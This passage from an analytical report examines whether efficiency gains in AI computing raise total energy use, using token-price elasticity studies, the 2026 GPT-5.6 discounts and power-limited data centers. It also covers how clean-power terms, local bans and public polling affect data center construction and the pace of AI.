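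Developers can also use an efficiency gain for longer reasoning, in which a model works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Luccioni and colleagues describe DeepSeek's R1 model, which took relatively little energy to train but needs more energy to run than earlier models because it writes much longer answers. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* predicts that even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times, the gains would probably go into deeper reasoning and larger deployments. Those gains are far larger than any that researchers have tested, but R1 shows how this could happen.

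Larger and more capable models have the same effect. The price of AI as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid stayed about the same because they moved to better models. Measuring only the volume of text would miss any increase in the energy used per word.

Sellers may keep the savings from efficiency instead of lowering prices. Customers then have no reason to use more, although the seller can spend the profit on new data centers. Where a site cannot get more power, efficiency lets it do more computing with the same electricity, however strongly demand responds to price.

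### How buyers respond to lower prices

AI companies sell text to business customers by the token, a fragment of a word. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied token sales on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They estimated the elasticity using only OpenRouter's open models, which anyone can download and run.

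Price sensitivity is hard to measure mainly because better models cost more and also attract more buyers, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. A comparison that ignored quality gave an elasticity of only 0.55. But many companies offer the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could compare daily sales of nearly identical products. That raised the estimate to 1.08, and to 1.11 after they allowed for lasting differences between sellers and for daily changes in each model's popularity.

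An elasticity of 1.11 would imply a slight backfire whenever the whole cost falls, but the researchers concluded that the scope for a Jevons effect was limited. Their estimate includes customers who switch between sellers, which adds nothing to total use. Suppose two companies run the same model and each sells 100 tokens. One cuts its price by 10 percent and sells 111, but 8 of the extra 11 come from its rival. That seller's elasticity is 1.1. Total sales, however, rise only from 200 to 203 tokens, or 1.5 percent, while the average price falls about 5 percent, so the elasticity for the whole market is 0.3. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, which increases switching.

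The 0.3 is invented, because the researchers had no estimate for the whole market. Their argument shows only that the market elasticity in the short run is below 1.1, and probably below 1. Demirer and colleagues say a Jevons effect could still appear in the longer run, because companies take time to decide whether and how to use AI.

They also compared use before and after new models came out. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced its predecessor almost token for token. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not especially capable, seemed to add to total use without taking much from other models. The researchers caution that other events could have affected the results. Still, the difference suggests that cheap models attract some new use.

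Lisk (2026) instead grouped models into broader products, because the prices of individual models barely changed over 27 weeks, and found an average elasticity of 0.78. With that elasticity, halving the total cost of computing would reduce energy use by about 14 percent. The estimate also includes switching between models, mostly from one open model to another or from one proprietary model to another.

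The journal version of the Demirer study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract mentions neither the elasticity nor the Jevons paradox. The working paper had called its elasticities preliminary, and they are best treated that way, though their absence from the abstract is not a retraction. The journal version puts more weight on quality. Firms are "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall", according to a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The token-weighted median capability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

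All of these estimates concern businesses that pay by the token. People who use a chatbot free or for a flat monthly fee pay nothing extra for another question, so cheaper computing affects them only indirectly, through what the company decides to offer, such as longer answers or unrequested AI summaries. Studies of token prices can't measure that indirect effect.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A sale in the summer of 2026 provided a larger test. From July 27 to August 14, customers who bought two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, through OpenRouter got 50 percent off. On July 30 OpenAI also cut its own list prices, by 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna. The more capable Sol stayed at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use with the weeks before the sale:

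| Model | Total price cut from July 30 | Daily tokens compared with before | Implied daily spending compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | About 1.4 times |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | About 2.2 times |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times | About 1.1 times |

Customers spent more on Luna and Terra even though each token cost much less. The implied elasticities are about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra, high enough to raise total energy use if they held across the whole market and the price cuts reflected equal energy savings. All three models were less than three weeks old, so some growth was likely anyway, but Sol's slow growth suggests that the discounts caused most of the jump.

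Much of that growth probably came from users switching models. Terra and Luna went from 0.7 to 7.8 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter, a gain of 7.1 percentage points, while other companies' models lost 5.3 points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. But a model's share can fall while its use rises, and OpenRouter reports that use of other companies' models rose gently during the sale, although use of Anthropic's did not. The extra tokens therefore didn't come only from existing use of rival models. The discounts either created new use or captured growth that would otherwise have gone to rivals, and market shares alone don't show which.

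OpenRouter also could not see whether customers had switched to it from buying directly from OpenAI. They had a reason to switch, because the 50 percent discount applied to purchases through OpenRouter. The tokens of any who switched would appear as growth on OpenRouter even if they used no more AI than before.

OpenRouter also reports that about 32 percent of the customers who used Terra or Luna during the sale continued afterward. In the six days after the sale, daily use of the two models was 1.38 times the sale average, which OpenRouter attributed mostly to a few very large customers. This is weak evidence that cheap trials create lasting demand at full price, because OpenAI's own price cuts remained in force and Luna still cost 80 percent less than at launch. But use rose just after both models' prices doubled from their sale levels, so other factors clearly contributed to the growth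 too.

### The 2010s and the years since

American data centers' electricity use stayed at about 60 terawatt-hours a year in the mid-2010s, even though their services grew fast. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency was largely enough to contain the impact of growing computation in that period. They also cite work by the energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet on alarming forecasts from the dot-com boom, which proved wrong partly because they didn't account for better efficiency.

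American data centers' electricity use more than tripled between 2016 and 2024, growing by about 16 percent a year on average. Luccioni and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of computing has historically doubled about every 1.57 years. At that pace, computing can grow 56 percent a year without using more electricity. If efficiency doubled only every three years, computing could grow 26 percent a year before electricity use rose.

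Hardware gains are becoming harder and more expensive to achieve as chips approach physical limits, according to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. Some of the gains of the 2010s were also hard to repeat, because they came from moving work out of small server rooms into large, well-run data centers, which a company can do only once. Software may have more room for improvement, as Google's 33-fold reduction suggests, but software gains lower the whole cost of computing and so cause more rebound.

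Electricity use in the 2010s and 2020s doesn't prove that efficiency works or that it backfires, although people often cite the first decade for one claim and the second for the other. Use would have stayed flat if demand had grown quickly for reasons unrelated to efficiency and efficiency had canceled that growth, in which case use would have risen sharply without the efficiency gains. Use would also have stayed flat if demand had grown only because efficiency made computing cheaper, with a rebound of 100 percent. In that case, it would have been flat even without the gains.

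### Whether efficiency caused the growth

A group led by the Google engineer David Patterson predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training would "plateau, then shrink". Luccioni and colleagues reply that greater efficiency may well increase AI's footprint instead of shrinking it. They note that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though its chips had become more efficient. Data centers' total energy use has also risen while their average power usage effectiveness (PUE) has steadily improved.

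These facts show that efficiency doesn't guarantee lower total use, but they don't show that efficiency caused the growth. Computing could have grown because AI became more useful, because investors were willing to pay for it, or because companies feared falling behind rivals. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that companies disclose too little to separate growth that AI caused from growth that would have happened anyway, and that the Jevons paradox oversimplifies how technologies spread.

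Google's 37 percent growth shows how much depends on the missing information. Suppose, for illustration, that Google had halved both the energy and the cost of each computation that year. Its electricity use went from 100 units to 137, so its computing must have gone from 100 to 274. Two very different accounts fit these numbers:

| | Demand ignores price (elasticity 0) | Demand responds to price (elasticity 1.1) |
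|---|---|---|
| Computing with the efficiency gain | 274 | 274 |
| Electricity with the efficiency gain | 137 | 137 |
| Computing without the efficiency gain | 274 | 128 |
| Electricity without the efficiency gain | 274 | 128 |
| Effect of the gain on electricity use | −50% | +7% |

Google's estimate of avoided emissions is sound only if something close to the first account is true. The argument of critics who blame efficiency for the growth in electricity use depends on the second. An outsider who sees only that efficiency and electricity use are both rising cannot tell which account is right.

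Growth can also improve efficiency. A GPU can handle many requests at once for little more energy than one, so a busy service uses less energy per request than a quiet one. Google's per-prompt energy figure includes idle machines, whose electricity is spread across more prompts as the service grows. A company with a rising power bill also has more reason to pay engineers to reduce it. Some of the correlation between efficiency and growth is therefore probably due to growth improving efficiency.

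There is still a good argument that efficiency caused some of the growth, because few customers would buy today's volume of AI at 2023 prices, when the same capability cost about a thousand times as much. Backfire would require a much larger effect. If energy per answer had fallen as far as the price, the price cut alone would need to have increased use more than a thousandfold. The short-run studies suggest that buyers respond less than that. The response could be strong enough for backfire over several years, as companies reorganize their work around cheap AI, but nobody has yet measured it.

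Luccioni and colleagues suggest preserving efficiency savings by making resources more expensive, such as through a carbon tax on data center use. Suppose the tax fell only on electricity in the example of the better algorithm, which halves the whole cost of computing. With an elasticity of 1.1, electricity would have to cost about 65 percent more to stop total energy use from rising. To preserve the full 50 percent saving, its price would have to rise elevenfold, because electricity is such a small part of what AI costs.

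## How power supply and efficiency affect the pace of AI

The rebound formula assumes that a company can buy as much electricity as it wants. Many AI developers can't, because getting a grid connection often takes longer than constructing the data center. When power is the limit, an efficiency gain lets a developer do more computing with the same electricity, and some of that computing is used to develop better models.

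### What efficiency does when power is the limit

Suppose a site's grid connection limits it to 100 megawatts. The operator improves the cooling and power supply, which lowers the PUE from 1.3 to 1.1:

| | PUE 1.3 | PUE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Power the site draws (megawatts) | 100 | 100 |
| Power that reaches the computers | 76.9 | 90.9 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 23.1 | 9.1 |

The computers get 18 percent more power (90.9 ÷ 76.9 = 1.18), and the site's electricity use stays the same. If the operator had kept the same computers, the site's draw would have fallen to 84.6 megawatts, the expected saving of 15.4 megawatts. The actual saving is zero, so the rebound is 100 percent, however customers respond to prices.

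Operators prefer extra computing to saving electricity because the computing is worth far more. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, estimates that a 100-megawatt data center with current Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, 18 percent more computing would add about $36 million a month. Electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the paper's baseline, so using 15 percent less of it would save under $1.5 million a month. Buying the chips needed to use the extra power would absorb a large part of the $36 million, but the remainder would still be several times the electricity saving.

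More efficient chips have the same effect. In the earlier rebound example, a chip that halved the energy per computation cut total energy use by 47 percent. But at a site with fixed power, the operator uses the freed power to run more of the new chips, so computing doubles and electricity use doesn't fall. Chips and software also have more room to improve than cooling and power supply, where Google has little left to gain.

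Some water pledges, by contrast, reduce the computing a data center can do with its power supply. Google estimates that water cooling uses about 10 percent less energy than air cooling across a data center. A site with fixed power that switches to air cooling therefore loses about 10 percent of its computing. This gives a developer short of power a reason to resist air cooling even where electricity is cheap.

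### Wider access and a further frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, ask who benefits when a dollar of training goes further. Their model has two steps:

computing = f_h(dollars spent)

performance = f_a(computing)

The first function, f_h, improves when chips deliver more operations per dollar. The second, f_a, improves when better algorithms get the same performance from fewer operations. Either improvement makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets every developer get better performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

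According to the historical rates they cite, the computing that GPUs deliver per dollar doubled about every two years, and the computing needed for one image-recognition task halved every nine months. Together, these rates would double what a training dollar buys about every six and a half months. Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on a training run and another spends $10 million. The smaller developer would match the larger one's current model once a dollar buys a hundred times as much, which would take about 3.6 years. But the larger developer's next $1 billion would also buy a hundred times as much by then, so the gap between them would be the same. The rate for image recognition may not apply to chatbots, but a different rate would change only how long the smaller developer takes to match that model.

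Pilz and colleagues discuss several conditions that change this result. If a task has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits with near-perfect accuracy, the leader can't improve much further and others catch up. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, others get the capability without paying for the training. But leaders have increased their spending faster than everyone else and kept some of their best algorithms private, both of which widen the gap.

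In this model, efficiency means performance per dollar, while in environmental debates it means performance per kilowatt-hour. The two are only loosely connected when power is plentiful, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. When power is the limit, megawatts replace dollars as the scarce input, so every gain in computing per megawatt helps the largest developers build more capable models and helps smaller ones follow.

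An 18 percent gain is modest for this field. The computing used to train the largest models doubled about every six months from 2010 to the early 2020s, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. At that pace, computing grows 18 percent in about six weeks. A chip that doubles computing per megawatt gives a developer that can't get more power about six months of growth.

Public data from 2025 and 2026 support parts of the model but can't test all of it. The largest spenders have kept spending. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to put about $670 billion into computing in 2026, and report that Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The access effect is also visible in the thousandfold fall in the price of AI as capable as GPT-4.

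Developers rarely disclose what share of each efficiency gain they use for training and research. OpenAI passed on at least part of its savings on Luna as lower prices, which increased use. Serving more customers speeds up the next model only indirectly, through added revenue. The performance effect describes what efficiency makes possible, but a developer may choose to use only some of it.

### Whether clean power costs enough to slow anyone

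Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that electricity generally costs less than 10 percent of an American AI data center's revenue. They also cite an estimate by the investment firm New Street Research that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as the electricity costs. A developer that pays somewhat more for clean power therefore still spends most of its money on chips.

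The Carnegie researchers built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center over a 12-year life, covering construction, equipment, taxes, electricity and revenue in ten countries. In the United States the center is worth about $10 billion. They then changed one condition at a time:

| Change | Loss of value (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | 550 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
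| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Electricity price rises by half | 221 |
| Opening three months late | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

A year's delay costs the center 5.5 percent of its value, which is more than it would lose if the price of its electricity doubled. A center that earns nearly $200 million a month would take in over $2 billion in that year, but the loss is much smaller because opening late mostly postpones revenue and spending. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that how soon a site can start running its chips, known as time to power, matters more than any other supply-side condition.

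The premium for clean power depends on how strictly the buyer matches it to consumption. Annual matching with cheap certificates costs very little. The Princeton researchers found that hourly matching could add more than $20 per megawatt-hour. If the data center otherwise pays $80, a $20 premium raises its electricity price by 25 percent. Losses in the Carnegie model rise in proportion to that price, so the increase would cost about $110 million, or 1.1 percent of the center's value, the same as opening about two months late.

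The price of clean power is unlikely to slow a well-funded developer. Even a contract that doubled the electricity price would harm the developer less than a year's wait for power. Many developers already pay extra to get power sooner by generating it on site, usually with gas. In most places, this costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid electricity.

The conclusion is weaker for companies with thin margins, because power costs matter more when data centers are less profitable. In the Carnegie model, demand for AI matters more than electricity or delay, since a 5 percent rise in revenue increases the center's value by about 8.5 percent. Low profitability could soon be relevant. Gartner, a research firm, expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue, according to MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown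 Might be Good for AI Developers*. A company that relies on borrowed money to rent out computing could struggle to absorb a 25 percent increase in its power bill.

The model also uses public data and many debatable assumptions, as its builders acknowledge, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The model measures only what one data center is worth to its owner. A delay that costs an owner $550 million may have little effect on the field as a whole if another site opens in the meantime.

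### Environmental terms that cost time

Clean power can still slow a developer if it arrives late. The strictest rule would require new clean plants to be running before a data center connects. It would answer the objection that existing fossil plants supply the new demand, and would come closer to guaranteeing additionality than any current accounting standard.

Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, objects to any requirement to wait for new plants. He told investors in August 2026 that "we're never going to build this economy" that way and that the United States "might as well hand over the keys to China", the American Nuclear Society reports. Dominguez has a commercial interest, since Constellation sells power from existing plants and would lose customers under such a rule, but he is right that the wait would be long.

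Figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what waiting for power costs. In 2024, new American power projects above 20 megawatts took a median of 30 months to get approval to connect to the grid and another 35 months to begin operating. A typical AI data center takes about 24 months from approval to running its first chips. If a company started a power project and a data center on the same day, the finished data center would sit without power for about 41 months. If each year of delay cost 5.5 percent of the center's remaining value, the company would lose about 18 percent of the center's value, or $1.8 billion.

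A milder rule would cause much less delay. It could let a developer contract with plants that are already well along in the queue, or connect first and accept a deadline for the new supply. With nuclear deals, the delay would depend on the project. The Crane restart should take about three years from its announcement, so a data center that had to wait for it would be delayed by about a year if construction began when the contract was signed. A data center that had to wait for the Calvert Cliffs uprates would be waiting until at least 2030.

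Limits on gas plants at data center sites would also delay data centers. Developers call this power "behind the meter" because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it can get a site running a year or more sooner than waiting for the grid. They think that without it, American timelines would be closer to Germany's, where a project takes about 42 months. A ban on these plants would address both the climate objection and complaints about local air pollution, but it would probably slow AI more than any rule about certificates.

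On-site gas power is taking longer to install. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028, and large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive. As the wait grows, on-site solar panels and batteries become more competitive on speed as well as emissions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments support them as a source of power until a grid connection is ready.

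Governments can also attach environmental terms to faster approval, which developers want more than cheap power. The Carnegie researchers suggest faster reviews for data centers that use clean energy or pay for grid improvements. Pennsylvania has tried a version of this. Governor Josh Shapiro's standards offer faster permits, tax incentives and coordinated state support to developers who meet them, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). The state House voted 134 to 68 to write the standards into law, but the Senate did not act.

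Judging by the Carnegie figures, developers would probably accept such an offer. If opening three months late costs $178 million, opening three months early should be worth about as much, which is more than the $110 million premium for hourly matching. A developer could therefore meet a strict clean-power condition and still gain financially, and the data center would open sooner. The bargain works only if the state can shorten the wait and the clean power is available in time.

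### Data centers that cut their use at peak hours

Grid operators need enough power plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest, typically on very hot or cold days. Some of that equipment is idle for most of the year. A data center that agrees to reduce its power use during peak hours can connect to a grid that has no room for another constant load. It can reduce its use by delaying training runs or other work that isn't urgent, moving requests to another region, or switching to batteries.

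Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated the potential in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They compared hourly demand on 22 of the largest American grid areas with the highest demand each had already served, and calculated how much constant new load would fit underneath if it sometimes gave way:

| Share of yearly electricity the new load gives up | New load that fits (gigawatts) |
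|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 |
| 0.5% | 98 |
| 1% | 126 |

A 100-megawatt data center that gave up 0.25 percent of its electricity over a year would go without 2,190 megawatt-hours, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours. In practice, the cuts would usually be partial and spread over more hours. At the Carnegie revenue figure, the center would lose about $6 million a year. If promising to make these cuts gets it connected a year earlier, it gains roughly $550 million.

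The Duke figures are best read as an upper limit on what flexibility alone can do, because they cover each area's total generating capacity, and a particular site may still need a new line or transformer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America. Many operators also dislike interrupting expensive chips, and chatbot users still expect answers on hot afternoons, when demand for power is high.

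Unlike the rule about new plants, flexibility lets data centers connect sooner, so it tends to speed up AI. It also satisfies critics who object to new power plants and the bills for them, but it does less for the climate. Outside peak hours, the data center draws ordinary grid power, and existing gas and coal plants may run more to supply it. A site that relies on diesel generators during the peak would also add local pollution on days when the air is often already bad.

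### How much bans and stalled projects delay AI

Local bans stop data center construction directly. A one-year ban in one state probably delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, according to an estimate by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The estimate is reported by Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental impact and is worried about advanced AI. It assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere, which Masley considers unrealistic. If he is right, the real delay would be even shorter. He doesn't give Narayanan's other assumptions, such as which state has the ban or how computing translates into progress.

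Construction figures suggest what Narayanan must have assumed in his estimate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data center projects, expects 38 gigawatts of capacity to come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. At that rate, developers add 22 to 43 megawatts in 5 to 10 hours. Many single data centers are larger than that, so either Narayanan was thinking of a state with little planned construction, or he assumed that a missing data center slows progress much less than its size suggests.

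The second explanation is plausible. Masley says that developers train the most advanced models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and that no ban he knows of has affected one. Most other data centers serve users or do work unrelated to AI. But a state that hosts one of those campuses isn't an average state, so the 5 to 10 hours shouldn't be applied to it.

Estimates of stalled capacity are far larger, and they differ because analysts count different things. SemiAnalysis found about 21 gigawatts of projects in areas with moratoriums but expected only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, to be late. Most of the moratoriums did not affect the projects because of their location, the permits they covered or their timing. At the 2027 rate, 2.3 gigawatts is about 22 days of construction. The count excluded a pause on permits in Texas and came before the November 2026 elections, when, according to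 MacCarthy and Klaus, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

Other counts include projects at earlier stages. Data Center Watch, cited in the newsletter Platformer, found that opposition had delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Bernstein Research classified 38 gigawatts of planned capacity as stranded, according to Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity*. The article calls that capacity North American, but 38 gigawatts is about 11 percent of a 338-gigawatt pipeline that it calls global, so some of it is probably elsewhere.

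The same article compares the 38 gigawatts with an American fleet of 15 gigawatts. That can't be the whole fleet, because 15 gigawatts running nonstop would use 131 terawatt-hours a year, and American data centers used 192 in 2024. But according to the article, Bernstein's figure also includes projects that will simply move.

The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes developers who respond to local opposition by turning to neighboring districts with weaker protections, including one who moved a project from Memphis across the state line. The institute argues that the federal government could deal with this effectively, and calls for a national moratorium. Masley, who opposes the backlash, thinks local bans mostly change where companies build. Moving a project still takes time, so a local ban can delay computing without preventing it.

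New York and Texas have tried larger restrictions. According to Sataua (2026) in *‘New York will lead the way’*, New York became the first state to halt new hyperscale data centers. The halt lasts until July 2027. In the same week, Meta raised the planned power capacity of its Louisiana site from 2 to 5 gigawatts, Kim reports in the newsletter Tech Brew. That 3-gigawatt increase is larger than all the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects local moratoriums to delay.

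Texas matters more, because developers have planned so much there. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections to the state's main grid until the grid operator finished an audit of the requests. The research firm BNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is more than a year of construction at the 2027 rate, but the figure covers requests to connect, some of which would never have become data centers. KERA News reported that about 300 large data centers could face delays and that the order did not cover many other projects (*Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026).

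In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to suspend permits related to data centers during the audit, according to Enerdata's *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns* (2026). *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, identified 35 permitting actions that Texas regulators took in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium. The capacity under an official pause is therefore a poor measure of how much construction has stopped.

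Opposition is also only one cause of delay. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute that widely repeated claim and trace it to a Bloomberg article that blamed shortages of electrical equipment from China. A project that is late because of a missing transformer would be late even without protests, so attributing the delay to environmental objections would overstate their effect.

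### What developers cut when computing is scarce

If computing becomes scarce, the effect on the pace of AI depends on what developers give up. MacCarthy and Klaus expect them to cut training. They argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and that OpenAI and Anthropic keep training bigger ones mainly because each fears falling behind the other. Scarcer data centers, they say, would make this training more expensive and a rival's breakthrough less likely, so both companies could concentrate on serving customers, which brings in the revenue. As evidence, they note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools.

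Masley, by contrast, expects restrictions on new data centers to make AI slower, more expensive and less available to the public while leaving the largest training runs mostly unaffected. A developer that believes the best model will win the market has good reason to protect training and let customers wait. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the same incentive, noting that better models bring more customers and better tools for building the next generation.

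The evidence so far favors Masley slightly. Spending on one expensive model is a poor measure of demand for capability in general, and customers have tended to move to better models as prices fell. Computing for users is also easier to place than training. Anthony (2026) reports in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* that SambaNova, a chip company, is selling air-cooled equipment that runs finished models in existing telecom and data center buildings because new sites take too long. This is a vendor's sales pitch, but if the approach works, it leaves more of the large new sites free for training. A long shortage could still prove MacCarthy and Klaus right, because developers need revenue to pay for training.

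Even a complete halt to the growth of computing would delay AI by less than the length of the halt, because algorithms would still improve. At the historical rates from Pilz and colleagues, training computing doubles every six months, and better algorithms halve the computing needed every nine months. A one-year freeze on computing growth would then mean missing two doublings. Once growth resumed, computing and algorithms together would make up two doublings in about seven months, so the freeze would set AI back by about seven months. The delay would probably be longer, because researchers need computing to test new ideas and algorithms would therefore improve more slowly during the freeze.

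## Whether the pledges win over environmental groups and the public

A local ban or a hostile city council can delay a data center that already has its power and chips lined up, so companies have a practical reason to win over their critics. Microsoft made one of the broadest attempts on January 13, 2026, with five promises to the American communities where it builds, owns and operates data centers:

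- to pay enough for electricity that its data centers don't raise other customers' prices
- to minimize its water use and replenish more than it uses
- to create jobs for residents
- to add to the local tax base
- to invest in local AI training and nonprofits

### How environmental groups answered Microsoft

Microsoft has promised to ask utilities and state regulators to set its electricity rates high enough to cover the infrastructure its data centers need, and in Wisconsin it supports a separate rate for "Very Large Customers". It also said it had contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation on the Midwestern grid, but did not say what kind of plants would provide it.

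Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, rejected Microsoft's plan the same day. In *Microsoft’s “Community-First AI” Plan is Corporate Greenwashing, Nothing More* (2026), the group's policy director, Mitch Jones, calls for an immediate halt to new data centers while people study the centers' effects on communities and AI's effects on society. None of Microsoft's promises could satisfy that demand, and Jones doubts that any regulation can make the industry harmless. A month earlier, the group had organized a letter in which more than 230 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium.

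Stand.earth (2026) gave Microsoft partial credit. The group wrote that the plan included important commitments and that other companies would do well to copy parts of it. Its main complaint was that Microsoft had not said how it would generate the power, apart from one passing reference to "clean electricity". Stand.earth asked for four things:

- new, local renewable power around the clock
- openness about energy costs, electricity use and water use
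- public consultation, including openness about negotiations with local governments
- the same treatment for towns that already have data centers

The first of these amounts to hourly matching with additional power from the same grid, which is stricter than anything Microsoft has delivered. Stand.earth also found gaps in the individual promises. Paying full cost in the future does not help customers whose bills have already risen. Cooling systems that use less water often rely on refrigerants that can leak and warm the climate. A finished data center rarely needs more than 100 or 200 workers.

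Stand.earth said in January that Microsoft had already given up its hourly matching goal, but in May more than 50 organizations signed an open letter asking the company not to abandon it. According to Stand.earth, the signatories included the Sierra Club, Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth U.S. and a group of Amazon employees.

Some of their objections are conditional. Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club said there is a way to advance technology without throwing out decades of progress on climate and health. Sarah Tracy, a former Amazon engineer, objected to the unlimited growth of AI, which no power contract would change. Steph Gans, of Clean Water for North Carolina, asked why residents of Person County should believe what Microsoft says about water. The company is planning a data center in the county, where coal ash has contaminated groundwater and which was entirely in extreme drought.

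Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had also signed the moratorium letter. A group can press a company to run its data centers on clean power while asking Congress to stop new ones, so a company that fully met the demand for clean power would still face the call for a moratorium. Microsoft's plan doesn't seem to have ended any group's campaign. But Stand.earth's reply shows that some groups distinguish between good and bad terms, and a plan that included new local renewables would have won more of their support.

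Microsoft's hourly goal was one of the strongest in the industry. It was also riskier for the company than a vaguer pledge, because it gave campaigners a precise standard to hold Microsoft to when its commitment seemed to waver.

### Polls about clean power

The public looks easier to persuade, at least in polls. Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, hired Global Strategy Group to survey 1,003 registered voters online in April 2026, with extra interviews in groups of particular interest. When the question named no energy source, 35 percent supported a data center in their community and 44 percent opposed it, according to *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026). When the data center would run on clean energy instead of fossil fuels, support exceeded opposition by 31 percentage points.

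Blue Rose Research, another polling firm, had asked 5,428 people a similar question around the start of February. It asked whether they would support or oppose an AI data center near their community that was "powered primarily by" one of two kinds of energy. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports that 53 percent supported and 28 percent opposed a data center powered by clean sources "like wind or solar". When the power came from fossil fuels "like coal or natural gas", 31 percent supported it and 47 percent opposed it.

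| Energy source named in the question | Poll | Support minus opposition (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New wind and solar instead of fossil fuels | Global Strategy Group | +39 |
| Clean energy instead of fossil fuels | Global Strategy Group | +31 |
| Clean sources like wind or solar | Blue Rose | +25 |
| None | Global Strategy Group | −9 |
| Fossil fuels like coal or natural gas | Blue Rose | −16 |
| New diesel or gas generators next to the data center | Global Strategy Group | −18 |
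| New coal plants | Global Strategy Group | −21 |

Conservatives in the Blue Rose poll supported even the fossil-fueled data center by 6 points, and the clean-powered one by 19. Global Strategy Group found that clean power made the most difference to liberals, Democratic women and college-educated voters. Men under 55 tended to support data centers whatever the energy source.

Opinion was more hostile in rural counties where officials had blocked or restricted a data center, developers had canceled one, or residents had organized against one. Climate Power's *Data Center Survey Analysis* (2026) reports that 26 percent of voters there supported a local data center and 55 percent opposed it, in a sample of 272 people with a margin of error of about 6 points. A majority supported a data center that ran on clean energy, though support was weaker than elsewhere. Voters in contested suburban and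 urban counties answered much like the rest of the country, so a nearby dispute doesn't always increase opposition.

Other polls found effects in the same direction. Stand.earth's *Virginia residents sour on data centers, according to several recent polls* reports that 52 percent of Virginia voters said they would be more likely to support a local data center that ran entirely on renewable energy, with no diesel generators or fossil-fueled plant on site. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a poll in which promises to cover electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm weakened support for statewide moratoriums.

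These polls mostly define clean power as wind and solar, while many of the companies' largest recent deals are for nuclear power. In May 2026 the Rainey Center, a policy research organization, asked 1,010 registered voters which source they would prefer if a company had to generate its own power for a nearby data center. Its *Data Centers* (2026) reports that 25 percent chose solar panels with batteries, 11 percent wind, 9 percent natural gas and 6 percent nuclear, while 22 percent wanted a mix. Voters who prefer another source might not object to a reactor restart, but a nuclear contract probably wouldn't get the 31-point lead that "clean energy" did.

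### The message about recycled water

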